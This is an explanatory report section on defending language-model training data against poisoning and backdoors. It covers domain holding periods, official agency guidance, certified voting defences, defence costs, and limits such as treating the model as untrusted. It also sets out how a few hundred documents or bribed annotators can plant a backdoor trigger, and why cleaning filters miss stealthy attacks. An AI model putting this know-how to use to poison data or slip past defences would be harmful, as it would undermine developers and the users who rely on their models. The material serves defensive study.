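*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) gives some idea of how long a developer might wait before checking a new website against security lists. Among 1.16 million domains used in attacks, the median time from registration to first detection was 60 days. About 30% were detected within a week, and 90% within 403 days. A check two months after registration might therefore catch about half of such domains.

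Those figures cover general abuse and include only detected domains. A website that publishes odd text for crawlers and never attacks its visitors might not appear on any security list. Waiting more than a year would still cost the attacker a little more, since *INFERMAL* found that registrars typically offer new customers low initial prices and charge full rates for renewal.

Common Crawl keeps its old archives, so a developer can train on last year's pages and check their domains today, which adds a holding period without delaying training. The model would know less about recent events. The holding period would not filter out state media, whose owners have no need to hide and can keep their websites running for decades.

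### Official guidance

Security agencies recommend many of these controls but don't specify what attacker budget to assume. In joint guidance published in May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners call for a signed, append-only database that records every change to the data. They also suggest that buyers consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models contain no known compromised data. They advise organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, they recommend random ordering, a freeze on edits, or any other reasonable method that makes an attacker keep control of the data for longer.

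One of the agencies' recommendations, adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples when there are few of them, fits a share budget better than a fixed count. This might help against an attempt to change ordinary behaviour. It is much less promising against a backdoor with an invented trigger, as Souly and colleagues showed later that year. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report has since highlighted their result as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk.

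NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers access controls, provenance and certified defences, including the voting method, but doesn't specify how many poisoned examples developers should expect. NIST also warns that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data than when the attack is stealthier. A filter that performs well in a test with 10% poisoned data may therefore miss an attack that uses 250 documents.

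In March 2026, agencies from eight countries added advice on supply chains in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). They tell organisations to quarantine outside data on separate systems, test it before use, and keep an inventory of each AI system's components. Training several models on different subsets of the data can expose a bad dataset, but the agencies accept that this may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

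The same guidance recommends real data over generated data, to avoid bias. For preference labels, that advice conflicts with security, since replacing annotators with a model removes the people an attacker could bribe. A developer has to decide for each dataset which risk is greater.

More detailed American guidance is still unfinished. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its proposed topics include a set of controls for developers, and it still builds on the 2025 taxonomy.

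### Guarantees against a generous budget

Assuming a budget large enough to cover real attackers largely rules out meaningful guarantees for pretraining on web text. Nobody has a certificate that covers 250 hostile documents across a full pretraining pipeline, let alone 26,000. But assuming a smaller budget would only make the proof easier, and the model would be no safer.

The objection is weaker for preference data, where counting bad annotators instead of bad pairs can make the guarantee more attainable. In the earlier example, 40 hostile annotators with 500 labels each produce 20,000 bad pairs. Withstanding that many bad pairs takat least 40,001 models, each trained on only two or three pairs. A defender who counts by annotator would need only 81 models if they all agreed, and each could train on about 1,200 pairs. This is still demanding because real models often disagree, but a defender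 could at least try it.

A defender can also seek a weaker guarantee, such as one that rules out a particular harmful reply instead of every change. A company might need the guarantee only for actions such as sending money or deleting files. It could also report the share of answers that remains certified at each budget. For example, reporting 95% against one hostile annotator and 40%† against ten would be much more informative to a customer than a single number.

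Where no guarantee is available, the developer can limit the damage. NIST suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model is an untrusted part of the system. A coding agent with a backdoor is less dangerous if it can't run commands without approval, however many documents it took to plant the backdoor.

### Preparing for attacks that may never come

The opposite objection is that assuming a worst-case budget wastes effort on attacks nobody mounts. The public record partly supports this, since no developer appears to have confirmed that an outsider poisoned the training data of a released model. NCSC-NZ and its partners write that malicious actors are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but they don't name the organisations.

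The budget a defender should assume depends on what the defence costs. Hashes and signatures are cheap, and identity checks also reduce ordinary fraud. Tripling the number of labels on 100,000 pairs would add about $417,000, at five minutes† per label and $25† an hour. If a successful attack would cost the company $50 million†, protection against attacks would justify that expense only if the extra labels cut the probability of a successful attack by at least 0.83 percentage points. They may still be worth buying to reduce honest mistakes.

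Some defences also make a clean model worse. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured this by applying eight backdoor-removal methods to image models that had no working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. One method, fine-pruning, lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had only 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Developers should run the same test on language models before adopting a defence they may never need.

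Waiting for a confirmed attack is riskier for pretraining data than for preference labels. A company that discovers bad preference labels can remove them and repeat the last stages of training, but Graf and colleagues warn that fixing poisoned pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch. Developers therefore have more reason to keep provenance records and use holding periods for web text than for preference labels, even though the evidence of real attacks on web text is no stronger.
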